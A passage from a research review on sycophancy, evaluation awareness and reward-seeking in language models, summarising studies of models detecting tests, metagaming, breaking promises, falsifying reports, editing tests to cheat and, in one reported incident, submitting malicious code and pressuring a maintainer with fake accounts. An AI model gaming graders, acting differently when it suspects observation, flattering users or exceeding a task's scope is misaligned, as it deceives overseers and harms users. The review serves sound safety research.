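Some deference is reasonable, because a user's opinion can be evidence. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, use Bayes' rule, which says how far evidence should move a belief, to separate reasonable updating from sycophancy. They ask a model how likely a claim X is, how likely some evidence E would be if X were true, and how likely E would be if X were false. The probability of X given E should then be:

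P(X|E) = P(E|X)·P(X) / [P(E|X)·P(X) + P(E|not X)·(1 − P(X))]

As an invented example, suppose the model gives Dana's fix a 60% chance of working. It is then told that the program ran for a day without an error, which it rates as 90% likely if the fix works and 30% likely if it doesn't. Bayes' rule raises the chance that the fix works to 0.54/(0.54 + 0.12), or about 82%. BASIL compares figures calculated this way with the probabilities the model states in three conditions.

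| What the prompt contains | Stated probability | Log-odds | Distance from 82% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evidence | 85% | 1.73 | 3 points |
| The evidence, and Sam's belief that the fix works | 88% | 1.99 | 6 points |
| The evidence, and the user's belief that the fix works | 94% | 2.75 | 12 points |

The log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), so moving from 94% to 97% is a larger change than moving from 50% to 53%. Sam's opinion moves the model's log-odds by 0.26. When the opinion is the user's, they move a further 0.76, which BASIL counts as sycophancy.

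Atwell and colleagues applied the measure to predictions about conversations and to judgements of what is moral or culturally acceptable. In one version of the test, the extra effect of the user ranged from 0.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.16 for a very small Llama model. Those shifts would move a model from 50% to 52% and 76%, respectively. For GPT-4o mini, 0.32 of the total shift of 0.40 appeared when the prompt mentioned a third party's opinion, which fits Shapira and colleagues' view that models respond to claims from many sources.

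Sycophancy can also bring a model closer to the right figure by accident. If the model had said 70% from the evidence alone and 80% after hearing Dana's opinion, it would have moved closer to 82%. Atwell and colleagues found that sycophancy increased the error of models that had already moved too far and usually reduced the error of those that had not moved far enough. This is largely arithmetic, since a model already above the target gets further from it by moving higher. Over all cases, the change in average error ranged from a fall of 3 points to a rise of 6, depending on the model.

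The 82% does not factor in anyone's opinion. If Dana is a good judge of her own code, her confidence should raise the model's estimate somewhat. Comparing her with Sam accounts for this only if the two are equally reliable, and the person who wrote a fix may be better informed than a bystander or more biased. So BASIL can show that the model gives the user's opinion extra weight, but not that it does so to please the user.

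### Agreement and praise

Different kinds of sycophancy may have different causes. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who claims that 18 − 12 = 5. The model might agree, call the user brilliant, or do both. The team used only problems that the models answered correctly under a neutral prompt, so ignorance couldn't explain a wrong answer.

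For each behaviour, researchers averaged a model's internal activations when the behaviour was present and subtracted the average when it was absent. Adding this difference to the activations while the model runs should strengthen the behaviour. In Qwen3-30B, strengthening either false agreement or praise hardly affected the other.

The researchers also conclude that false agreement is separate from agreement with true claims. Their main steering test is less convincing on this point because the model already agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones. Strengthening false agreement therefore couldn't have raised true agreement, and weakening true agreement couldn't have lowered false agreement. They report that the separation also held in harder tests, including open conversations.

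Shapira and colleagues' results also suggest that sycophancy is more than one behaviour. Removing the numbers that supported factual deference had no consistent effect on inflated feedback or excessive validation of users' personal views. An explanation for a wrong answer about arithmetic may therefore not explain flattery.

### What do users want to hear?

Flattery is easier to see as a guess about what the user wants. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) asked models to describe what the writer of a message was probably thinking and seeking. When messages asked for personal advice or described personal conflicts, the most common two-word phrase in the models' replies was "seeking validation". For a broader sample of chatbot use, the common phrases were mostly about creative writing.

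These guesses were only moderately accurate. Human annotators chose the best of three guesses that a model had ranked 1st, 5th and 10th. They picked the model's top guess more than 40% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. None of the annotators had written the messages, so they were also guessing.

A model's assumptions about the user appear to affect its behaviour. Cheng and colleagues found patterns in two Llama models' internal numbers that tracked assumptions such as "the user wants emotional support". Strengthening these patterns made the models validate users more, and weakening them made the models validate users less. The effect on factual sycophancy was small and inconsistent, as we would expect if factual sycophancy depends more on how the model weighs claims. The patterns may also capture features of language that accompany an assumption. For instance, strengthening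 the pattern for "the user wants objectivity" unexpectedly made answers less direct.

To test the assumptions, the researchers asked people what kind of support a question called for. One group judged what the asker was seeking from other people, and another imagined asking an AI the same question.

| Questions | Expected comfort or validation from people | Expected it from an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Posts asking whether the writer was in the wrong | 68% | 54% |
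| Statements written to seek validation indirectly | 94% | 58% |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that models have learned what people want from each other and don't adjust for what people want from an AI. But one group reported what somebody else was seeking, and the other reported what they themselves would expect. People may expect facts from an AI and still hope for comfort. In a further test with more closely matched questions, annotators again expected users to want more information and practical help from an AI than from a person. Even so, more than half the answers about AI were comfort or validation, so a model that assumes a user wants reassurance about a personal conflict will often be right.

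### Do users think less of a model that disagrees?

People may not reward what they say they want. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, cite an international survey in which people most often named truthfulness as the value they expect of AI. In their own study, they had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, and another 198 use one for feedback on emails. The "objective" version had instructions to put accuracy before agreement. In a separate test where simulated users pressed for a wrong answer, it was accurate 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the most sycophantic one.

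People rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. They didn't rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one, which was already fairly sycophantic. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that, if anything, people liked a chatbot less when the researchers made it more sycophantic than usual.

Other studies find a clearer preference for agreement. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried three chatbots, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one over a neutral one and a challenging one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, not that its advice was the most useful. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that people were 13% more likely to say they would use a model again for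 similar questions if it had been sycophantic.

The third link in the chain is therefore partly true. A model that predicted people would think less of it for disagreeing would often be right, but it would be wrong to predict that more agreement always wins more approval. People's reactions also depend on the kind of flattery. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* by Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), people who rated conversations tended to think well of enthusiastic chatbots and badly of fawning ones, with mixed views of uncritical agreement. These studies show how users react, but not that a model predicts the reaction or acts on the prediction.

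### Looking good on a personality test

Personality tests come closer to metaperception, since the answers affect how an assessor sees the respondent. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave models a 100-question personality test in separate batches. When each batch had 20 questions instead of one, GPT-4 described itself as more outgoing, agreeable and conscientious, and less anxious. Its scores moved by an average of 1.2 standard deviations of human scores.

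GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 needed only five questions to recognize, more than 90% of the time, that the questions came from a personality test. Telling GPT-4 this directly had about the same effect on its scores as showing it five questions at once. Reversing the wording of the questions reduced the shift in scores by only about half, so a tendency to agree with any statement can't fully explain it.

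The models may have recognized a test and tried to look good, but recognizing a test is different from having a belief about what the assessor will think. They might also have been imitating the way people usually answer such questions. Researchers cannot check the answers against a model's "true" personality.

Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, had nine newer models answer as 50 invented people with assigned personalities. The models answered once when told to be honest and once when told to make the best possible impression. The second set of answers was much more flattering on ordinary rating scales, but the difference shrank when the models had to choose between statements that were about equally desirable. So the models can read social norms well enough to tell which answers look good, but the experiment doesn't show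 how often they use this knowledge unprompted.

An audience may affect a model's style more than its factual answers. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) found that models' language changed systematically when prompts described monitoring, whereas Shapira and colleagues found little change in multiple-choice answers.

### Misreading or misuse?

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that models were more sycophantic on average when given information about the user, which suggests that sycophancy does not come mainly from knowing too little about the user. They wrote 3,298 messages designed to draw a sycophantic reply, each in the voice of a particular invented person, and tested 14 models. Placing a short profile of that person just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini.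 A profile of somebody else made little difference.

A profile may also have made a user's claim seem more credible, so this doesn't prove that the models used it to please the user. But the models also agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages that signalled little openness to disagreement, compared with 14.0% of those that signalled a lot. We would expect this if models correctly infer what a user wants to hear and then say it. The grader's reference information included the openness labels, which may have influenced its verdicts.

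A chatbot can harm users even when it knows exactly what they believe. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, asked 557 people to work out a hidden rule behind sets of three numbers, starting with 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three were even. After each set, people told a chatbot their current guess, and it gave them another set. When the chatbot was instructed to choose sets that fitted their guess, 8.4% found the rule, compared with 29.5% when it showed random sets of even numbers. With GPT-5.1's ordinary behaviour, only 5.9% found the rule, yet people still became more confident. The chatbot couldn't have misread their beliefs about the rule, because they had just stated them.

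For factual questions, models seem to err mainly in how far they trust the user's claim. For personal questions, they probably overestimate how many users want reassurance, but much of the problem is that they act on this guess even when it is right. None of these studies measures how much each problem contributes to sycophancy. Researchers could test this by asking real users what they want, giving a model those answers in place of its own guesses, and measuring how much sycophancy remains.

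## How well can models tell that they are being tested?

When asked directly, leading models can usually tell a test from real use, but they also often mistake real use for a test. The ability to distinguish the two is called evaluation awareness. A model's reasoning about its overseer starts here, because it must judge whether anyone is testing it before it can guess what the tester wants.

Recognising a test takes little nested reasoning. The thought "someone set this up to see what I do" attributes one intention to one person, so it is first-order at most. It is still difficult, because nobody tells the model who it is dealing with. A request to fix a billing program could come from Dana or from a tester imitating her. The model can miss the test and take the tester for Dana, or raise a false alarm and take Dana for a tester. A miss is usually harmless, and it suits testers, who want to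 see how the model behaves in ordinary use. A false alarm is riskier, because a model that thinks the customers are invented may be careless with real bills.

### Asking models directly

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had 12 models judge 746 transcripts. Of these, 413 came from tests of skills such as programming or traits such as honesty, and 333 represented real use, mainly public chats and coding sessions that people had shared. After each transcript, the model answered up to five questions, such as whether the exchange mainly benefited someone who needed a task done or someone assessing a model. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

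The researchers summarized each model's performance as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen piece of real use, counting a tie as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

| Developer | AUROC, oldest model to newest |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5: 0.76; Sonnet 4.6: 0.88; Opus 4.6: 0.89 |
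| OpenAI | GPT-4.1: 0.78; GPT-5.1: 0.80; GPT-5.4: 0.83 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 0.76; Gemini 3.1 Pro: 0.87 |
| Four developers of open models | 0.78 to 0.81 |

All three companies' newer models did better than their older ones. Anthropic's gain may also be partly due to model size, since Haiku is its small model. Gonzales (2026) reports in *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* that OpenAI has acknowledged that its models get better at recognizing tests with each generation.

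Part of each score comes from the mix of transcripts. About three-quarters of the tests were chats, compared with just over half of the real use, and the rest were tasks in which a model used tools. A judge that called every chat a test and every tool-use task real would score 0.60 from the format alone, though all 12 models scored far higher.

### Misses and false alarms

AUROC depends only on how a model ranks the transcripts, so it doesn't show how often the model mistakes real use for a test or a test for real use. Suppose a model answered "test" to every question about tests and to 80% of the questions about each piece of real use. Its AUROC would still be 1, the highest possible score. Li and colleagues chose AUROC partly because asking a model about tests may make it more suspicious of every transcript, and an equal rise in suspicion leaves the ranking unchanged.

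Their more detailed results suggest that leading models miss few tests but raise many false alarms. On each of 13 sets of tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro missed at most 10% of transcripts, whichever question it was asked. In a separate experiment, six models answered two questions about real coding sessions, and about half of their answers were "test". The two experiments used different questions and partly different models, so their results can't be combined into one pair of error rates. The coding sessions also showed a model using tools that the model judging them didn't have, which may have made the sessions look artificial.

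Some of the false alarms may not have been mistakes. Models lose marks for classifying any transcript that the benchmark labels as real use as a test, but some of those transcripts closely resemble tests. Twenty are red-team prompts, in which people deliberately try to provoke a model into bad behaviour. Another 20 come partly from Real Toxicity Prompts, a collection that the benchmark also uses as a test.

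### Which question, and whose transcript?

Models' answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. When asked about the motive behind transcripts from two sets of realistic work tasks, GPT-5.4 said "test" for at most 5% of them. When asked whether the same transcripts came from a benchmark or from real use, it nearly always said "test". Both answers are defensible, since a tester can set a task that somebody might really need done.

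In one task, models had to build a profit-and-loss spreadsheet and were told that somebody would grade their final message. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro took this as clear evidence of a test. GPT-5.4 reasoned that real work gets reviewed too, as Dana's reviews show.

An earlier benchmark, from 2025, used the same five questions for every model, after choosing them for how well they worked with GPT-4.1. Li and colleagues instead picked the best questions for each model from a pool of 20. This raised AUROC by up to 0.08, though some models gained nothing. A low score under the older method could therefore mean that the questions didn't suit the model.

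How real a transcript looks also depends on which model wrote it. In the experiment with coding sessions, six models judged sessions that the same six models had written. The writer's identity accounted for 11.25% of the variance in scores, though it should have made no difference. Every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's sessions as the most like real use.

Something in Claude's style must have made its sessions seem real, because the users' requests don't explain the effect. When the researchers kept only the first message of each session and had the judges reply to it, the sessions that had come from Claude looked the most like tests. The effect also remained when the judges rewrote up to the last nine messages.

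A statistical correction for the writer's identity, which the scores in the table don't include, raised AUROC by a further 0.03 to 0.07. That is at least as much as each new OpenAI model in the table gained on the one before (0.02 or 0.03), so small differences between models mean little.

### Judging by appearance

Models can also mistake something that only looks like a test for a real one. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied 37 open models, most of them much smaller than the leading ones. On 500 chats, 24 of the models recognized tests better than chance. The best scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in earlier research. Training to follow instructions raised scores by 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family. A tenfold increase in size added only about 0.07, and extended reasoning gave no reliable gain.

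To separate format from purpose, the researchers then used 5,733 prompts in which some real requests looked like benchmark questions and some tests looked like casual chat. The best score fell to 0.622. Versions of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 recognized more than 90% of the tests in benchmark format, but they also mistook nearly 100% of the real requests in that format, such as a student pasting in a multiple-choice question, for tests.

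The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found that whether models can tell they are being tested can depend more on the task than on the setting. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four models from 2025 in a simulated AI company, where another model played the user and supplied the results of the tested model's actions. For comparison, they used records of AISI staff doing real work with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. They summarized the real tasks, ran them through the simulation, and asked models to pick out the test from each pair of real and simulated transcripts. Most models did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time.

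The same models did recognize tests of whether they would sabotage safety research. The simulation was the same, so they probably recognized these tests by their unusual tasks. In some tasks, the model had to help change the behaviour of a model with its own name. Souly and colleagues point out that such a task would arouse the same suspicion in real use. The model would then be most likely to mistake real use for a test in the rare, high-stakes situations that the tests are supposed to represent.

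### What models say without being asked

A model that can recognize a test when asked may never raise the subject itself. Souly and colleagues counted how often models mentioned that they might be in a test:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.5% | 36.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, pre-release | 12.7% | 17.1% |

Opus mentioned tests about half as often as Sonnet but was slightly better at recognizing them when asked. How often a model mentions tests is therefore a poor measure of how well it can recognize them, and a model may also suspect a test without writing it down. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* (2026) reports that researchers at Anthropic examined Claude Mythos Preview's internal workings during behavioural tests and found signs of such unwritten suspicion in about 29% of transcripts.

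In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared internal signals of test awareness with written mentions of testing in six open models. They gave each model 16 pairs of prompts, one saying it was talking to a real user and the other an AI evaluator, and recorded how its internal numbers differed between the two. This difference also separated real chats from questions in an honesty test, with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. But when the models answered 1,000 of the honesty questions, at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it suspected a test.

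The strength of the internal signal hardly predicted which answers would mention a test, with correlations below 0.19. This is weaker evidence of a disconnect than it seems, because all the questions came from one test, which left the signal little to distinguish, and there were few mentions to predict. Artificially strengthening the signal made the models mention tests more, so there is some connection between the signal and the mentions.

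More recent models far more often raise the possibility that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one of its tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the same figure but none for real use.

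All of those cases were tests, so the 96% doesn't measure how often the model raises false alarms. If it also wondered whether it was being tested in 95% of ordinary conversations, its wondering would be almost no evidence of a test. If it did so in only 1% of them, it would be very good at telling tests from ordinary conversations. A model may also raise the possibility of a test and then dismiss it, so considering the possibility is not the same as believing it.

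### How often would a "test" verdict be right?

When tests are rare, even a model that is good at detecting them will usually be wrong when it concludes that it is being tested. Suppose a model recognizes 80% of tests, mistakes 15% of real conversations for tests, and meets one test per thousand conversations. In a million conversations, it will correctly identify 800 of the 1,000 tests but mistake 149,850 of the 999,000 real conversations for tests. Only about 0.5% of the conversations it labels as tests will actually be tests.

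The same invented error rates give very different results when tests are more common:

| Share of conversations that are tests | "Test" verdicts that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 84% |
| 1 in 10 | 37% |
| 1 in 100 | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% |

The invented detector is about as good as the best real ones. Its AUROC would be about 0.91 if its scores followed two bell curves of equal width. The best model in EvalDetectBench scored 0.89, and correcting for the writer's identity would raise that to at least 0.92. Tests make up 55% of that benchmark, so the invented detector's verdict of "test" would be right 87% of the time there. If only one conversation in a thousand were a test, the detector would have to cut its false alarms from 15% to 0.08% for that verdict to be right even half the time. A stricter threshold could achieve this, but the detector would then miss more tests.

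The base rate of tests depends on the kind of request and on whether the model has been released. Somebody who asks for a pasta recipe is almost certainly a real user, while a request to help retrain an AI that reports wrongdoing too readily is much more likely to be a test. A model could reasonably be suspicious only of the second. Before release, when few real users can reach a model, it would nearly always be right to suspect a test, but there is a risk that it stays just as suspicious after release.

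### Does the belief change behaviour?

Recognizing a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. Nayan and colleagues gave 200 harmful requests to 35 of the open models in their study. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when the prompt said a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when it said the situation was real. Both statements made the models more cautious, so trying to please a grader can't fully explain the change. Only one of the study's 15 correlations between measures of awareness and behaviour was statistically significant.

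In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI found that telling models they were being evaluated did not significantly change their results on safety tests, though their beliefs about what a test was measuring did matter.

A newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, was much more sensitive than Fable 5.1 to the belief that it was being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the blogger peralice added a line to a programming task saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a single task, chosen because the model cheated on it, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

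These experiments measure the effect of telling a model about a test, not of the model's own suspicion. Anthropic has looked for that suspicion inside its models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites its finding that in 43% of audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice. The figures for three earlier models were 32% to 36%. As cheema argues, the percentage doesn't show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

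### Real people taken for simulated ones

The clearest documented cases of models mistaking something real for part of a test happened during tests. In July 2026, AISI tested Claude Mythos 5's hacking skills by having it retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The incident caused no real-world harm.

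Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. Models from other developers behaved similarly. The model was right that it was in a test but wrong to conclude that everybody it met was part of it. Its answer would still have been correct on a benchmark that measures only whether a model can tell a test from real use.

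The false belief may not have caused the attacks. In the recreated situations, Mythos 5 frequently attacked even when it said, if asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Its claim that they were simulated may have been more of an excuse than a reason. If so, better detection of tests would not have stopped it.

In four other incidents, the false belief came from the testers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes tests in which testers told Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. A configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet, and they broke into other organizations' systems. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. The search covered many tests and training tasks and looked for signs of internet access, so it provides little evidence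 about how often models mistake ordinary users for testers.

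## What happens when a model acts on its guess about the grader?

A model that recognizes a test still has to guess what the test rewards. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) gives the example of a test where the right response to a dangerous instruction is to refuse. A model may realize that it is in an alignment test and still wrongly conclude that it will score best by always following instructions.

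The model errs here because it can't see the scoring rules, not because it has lost track of nested beliefs. The harm from a wrong guess depends on how sensitive the model is to its beliefs about the grader, which researchers have now measured.

### Metagaming

In tabletop games, players metagame when they use knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. Schoen and Nitishinskaya use "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the task as described. A model asked to fix some code might reason about whether hidden tests will run after it submits. This counts as metagaming even if the model is wrong about the grading or doesn't decide whether it is in training, in a test or in real use.

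They studied OpenAI's o3 during a stage of training meant to improve its abilities, before any safety training. In alignment tests, the share of responses in which the model mentioned that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage included no alignment tasks. In tests of ability, it never mentioned alignment tests, but metagaming in the broader sense also increased.

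The model had probably become more likely to mention being tested, rather than better at spotting tests. When the researchers asked it directly to tell tests from real use, it did not improve significantly over the same period. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase either. In a test that gives the model an incentive to falsify a log, metagaming rose steadily while the length of its reasoning stayed about the same.

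The incentives in a task also affect how much a model reasons about being evaluated. In one test, the researchers told the model that it was in an evaluation and that a score above a threshold would block its release. Over training, it reasoned considerably more about being evaluated. When they changed the rule so that a score *below* the threshold would block its release, they saw no such increase.

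A model can also be wrong about who is testing it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that GPT-5 sometimes correctly inferred that it was being tested but named the wrong organization, such as Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say this may not be a real mistake, because the model seems to use "Redwood" for almost anything to do with AI safety or testing. In five of their own tests, "Redwood" appeared in the model's reasoning more often than "OpenAI". The wrong name would matter only if the model also thought Redwood rewarded different behaviour.

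Metagaming is rare in real use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled conversations with Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, within the company, and in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. These rates can't show where it is more common, because they cover different models and one counts conversations while the other counts replies. In the confirmed cases, the models never showed awareness of being in real use. But a model that recognizes real use has less reason to write about graders and is less likely to appear among these cases, so they don't show that models never recognize it.

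Newer models still metagame. METR (2026) observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment. Forkast, a news site, reports that OpenAI found more written metagaming in that model than in GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on the subject.

### Teaching two copies opposite facts

Reward-seeking means letting behaviour depend on what one believes the grader rewards. A model can metagame without seeking reward if it reasons about the grader but does not act on that reasoning. Reward-seeking is hard to detect from behaviour alone, because a reward-seeking model and a model that aims to do what its developers intend will act alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

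Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. Their method, Contrastive Synthetic Document Finetuning, has four steps:

1. The researchers choose two ways of doing something that exclude each other, such as building a list in Python with a loop or with a one-line "comprehension". They also choose an authority to set against the grader, such as users or OpenAI's leadership.
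2. A language model writes thousands of articles, memos and papers set in a world where the grader rewards comprehensions and the leadership prefers loops. It writes another collection in which the preferences are reversed.
3. The researchers train one copy of the model they are studying on each collection. The documents describe what the grader and the leadership want, never how an AI behaves, so the copies have no behaviour to imitate.
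4. Both copies do the same tasks, and the researchers count how often each uses comprehensions.

The measure of reward-seeking is the difference between the two copies:

gap = R(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − R(G prefers not-f, D prefers f)

Here f is the behaviour, R is how often a copy shows it, G is the grader and D is the opposing authority. In an invented example, the first copy uses comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 30%, so the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour. A model that sided with the opposing authority would have a negative gap. A gap of zero could mean that the model ignored both authorities or that they influenced it equally, because the formula measures the grader's influence relative to the opposing authority's.

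The team added the second authority to fix a problem in its early experiments, which taught models about only one. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that European law required comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership would want to obey the law, so it used comprehensions. Similarly, a model told only that graders like comprehensions might assume that users like them too.

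Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would take much less work, but a model may disbelieve the statement or take it as a sign of a test. The team tried this with GPT-5.5. When the user's message stated the preferences, the model favoured the grader by 19 and 40 points in two comparisons. After the researchers added a short tag hinting at a hidden task, it leaned slightly against the grader in both. In one case it wrote, "maybe this is trap to see if model chooses grading over OpenAI?" A model that reasons like this may still be trying to please a grader, but one it imagines is testing it rather than the one described in the prompt.

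### Keeping a promise to a supervisor

In one programming task, the model needs a restricted editing tool to finish, but to get access it has to promise a supervisor that it will never use the tool. It must then either leave the task unfinished or break its promise.

Højmark and colleagues took an early and a late checkpoint (saved versions of a model partway through training) from the same stage of o3's training that Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied. They trained one copy of each to believe that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and another copy to believe the reverse.

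| Checkpoint | Breaks promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Breaks promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In log-odds, the gaps are about 0.7 and 4.2.

The late checkpoint broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents. Learning that the grader rewards finishing therefore changed this rate little, while learning that it rewards honesty changed it a great deal. The late checkpoint may already have assumed that the grader rewarded finishing. The early checkpoint broke its promise less often after reading either collection, perhaps because both discuss honesty at length.

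In a second test, the model faces penalties unless it falsifies a report to regulators. The gap was again small early in training and large late in training. The researchers also measured three aspects of programming style across 14 tasks and four checkpoints. On average, the grader's influence grew over training, while comparisons between users, the leadership and European law changed much less. The grader's influence clearly grew in two of the four main tasks, and the results were mixed in the other two.

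Part of the gap's growth may come from better recall of the planted facts, which the late checkpoint mentioned more often in its reasoning. When the researchers counted only responses that recalled the facts correctly, the gap still grew on average. But this check is weak because it left very few responses from the early checkpoint, at most 1.1% in any of the ten tasks added to the main four.

These results all come from one training run, mostly on short tasks. The checkpoints had no safety training, so the 87% is not an estimate of how often the released o3 breaks promises.

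### Models trained to exploit their graders

To test the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to two models whose motives they had some reason to know. Redwood Research had trained both on programming tasks scored by automatic tests, and both had learned to cheat by editing the tests. If the method works, it should show that these models are more sensitive to beliefs about the grader than they were before this training.

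| Model | Gap before training that rewarded cheating | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

These gaps are for comprehensions on short Python tasks, averaged over three opposing authorities. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had learned something more general than one trick. The measurements agree with Redwood's independent impression that gpt-oss-120b took to reward-seeking faster and more openly than Kimi. The 33 points are also notable because they come from a model that OpenAI has released, with no added training in cheating.

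The researchers also trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one each to please the grader, the user and OpenAI's leadership. On the short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority every time. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader, though less than the original had. The researchers attribute this to its training, which had to overcome the original model's leaning. Even so, the method seems better at showing how a model has changed than whom it favours.

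### A model with a planted belief about its graders

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model beliefs of this kind by training it on documents about supposed biases in reward models, the programs that score answers during training. One made-up bias was that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of these biases, and it also exploited others that it had seen only in the documents.

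When someone asks this model for a recipe, it may add chocolate where it doesn't belong. The model can reason correctly from "reward models like chocolate" to "add chocolate", but the fault lies in the premise and in the decision to act on it. A model given the same documents that wasn't trying to raise its score would have the same false information about reward models but still write a good recipe.

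The researchers deliberately gave the model both the belief and the motive to act on it, so the case shows that the combination can produce bad answers, but not how often it arises in ordinary training.

### Sensitivity times error

The promise-keeping results can be used to estimate roughly how many more promises a model might break because of a wrong belief about the grader. Suppose the grader rewards honesty, but the model gives some probability to the false belief that it rewards finishing by any means. Suppose also that, as this probability rises, the rate of broken promises increases in a straight line between the two measured rates for each checkpoint.

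| Probability given to the false idea | Early checkpoint breaks promise | Late checkpoint breaks promise |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24% | 9% |
| 10% | 26% | 17% |
| 24% | 28% | 28% |
| 50% | 32% | 48% |
| 100% | 40% | 87% |

The late checkpoint is more honest than the early one when its belief is accurate, but less honest once it gives the false idea a probability above about 24%, even though honesty would earn it a better score. Each extra 10 points of error raises the rate of broken promises by about 8 points at the late checkpoint, which is the more sensitive of the two, and by less than 2 at the early one.

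The straight line is an assumption, and it would be wrong if the model acted on whichever idea it thought more likely. The measured figures also come from a world where the grader and the leadership always disagree. When they agree, a model might be more honest than the table suggests.

Dana's case works the same way. If the model predicts that its note will be scored on whether the job sounds finished, it may leave out that it never ran the tests, even though Dana would have given it full marks for telling her.

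No study has measured how often models are wrong about what a grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge such mistakes but set them aside, because any model can misjudge its target and further training usually reduces these errors. But training can correct a belief only in situations where somebody scores the model's output. In most real use nobody does, and a model may carry over an assumption from training that no longer holds.

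A model with an accurate belief about the grader can still behave badly if the grader rewards the wrong thing. If the grader does reward finishing at all costs, the late checkpoint was right about the grader when it broke its promises.

### When reasoning about a grader is harmless

Thinking about a grader is often part of doing a job well. A model that wonders whether Dana's tests cover leap years may write a better fix. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say that metagaming is not harmful in itself, and they found it alongside both good and bad behaviour. In one of their tests, the model reasoned more about oversight as training went on, but its rate of misbehaviour ended close to where it started.

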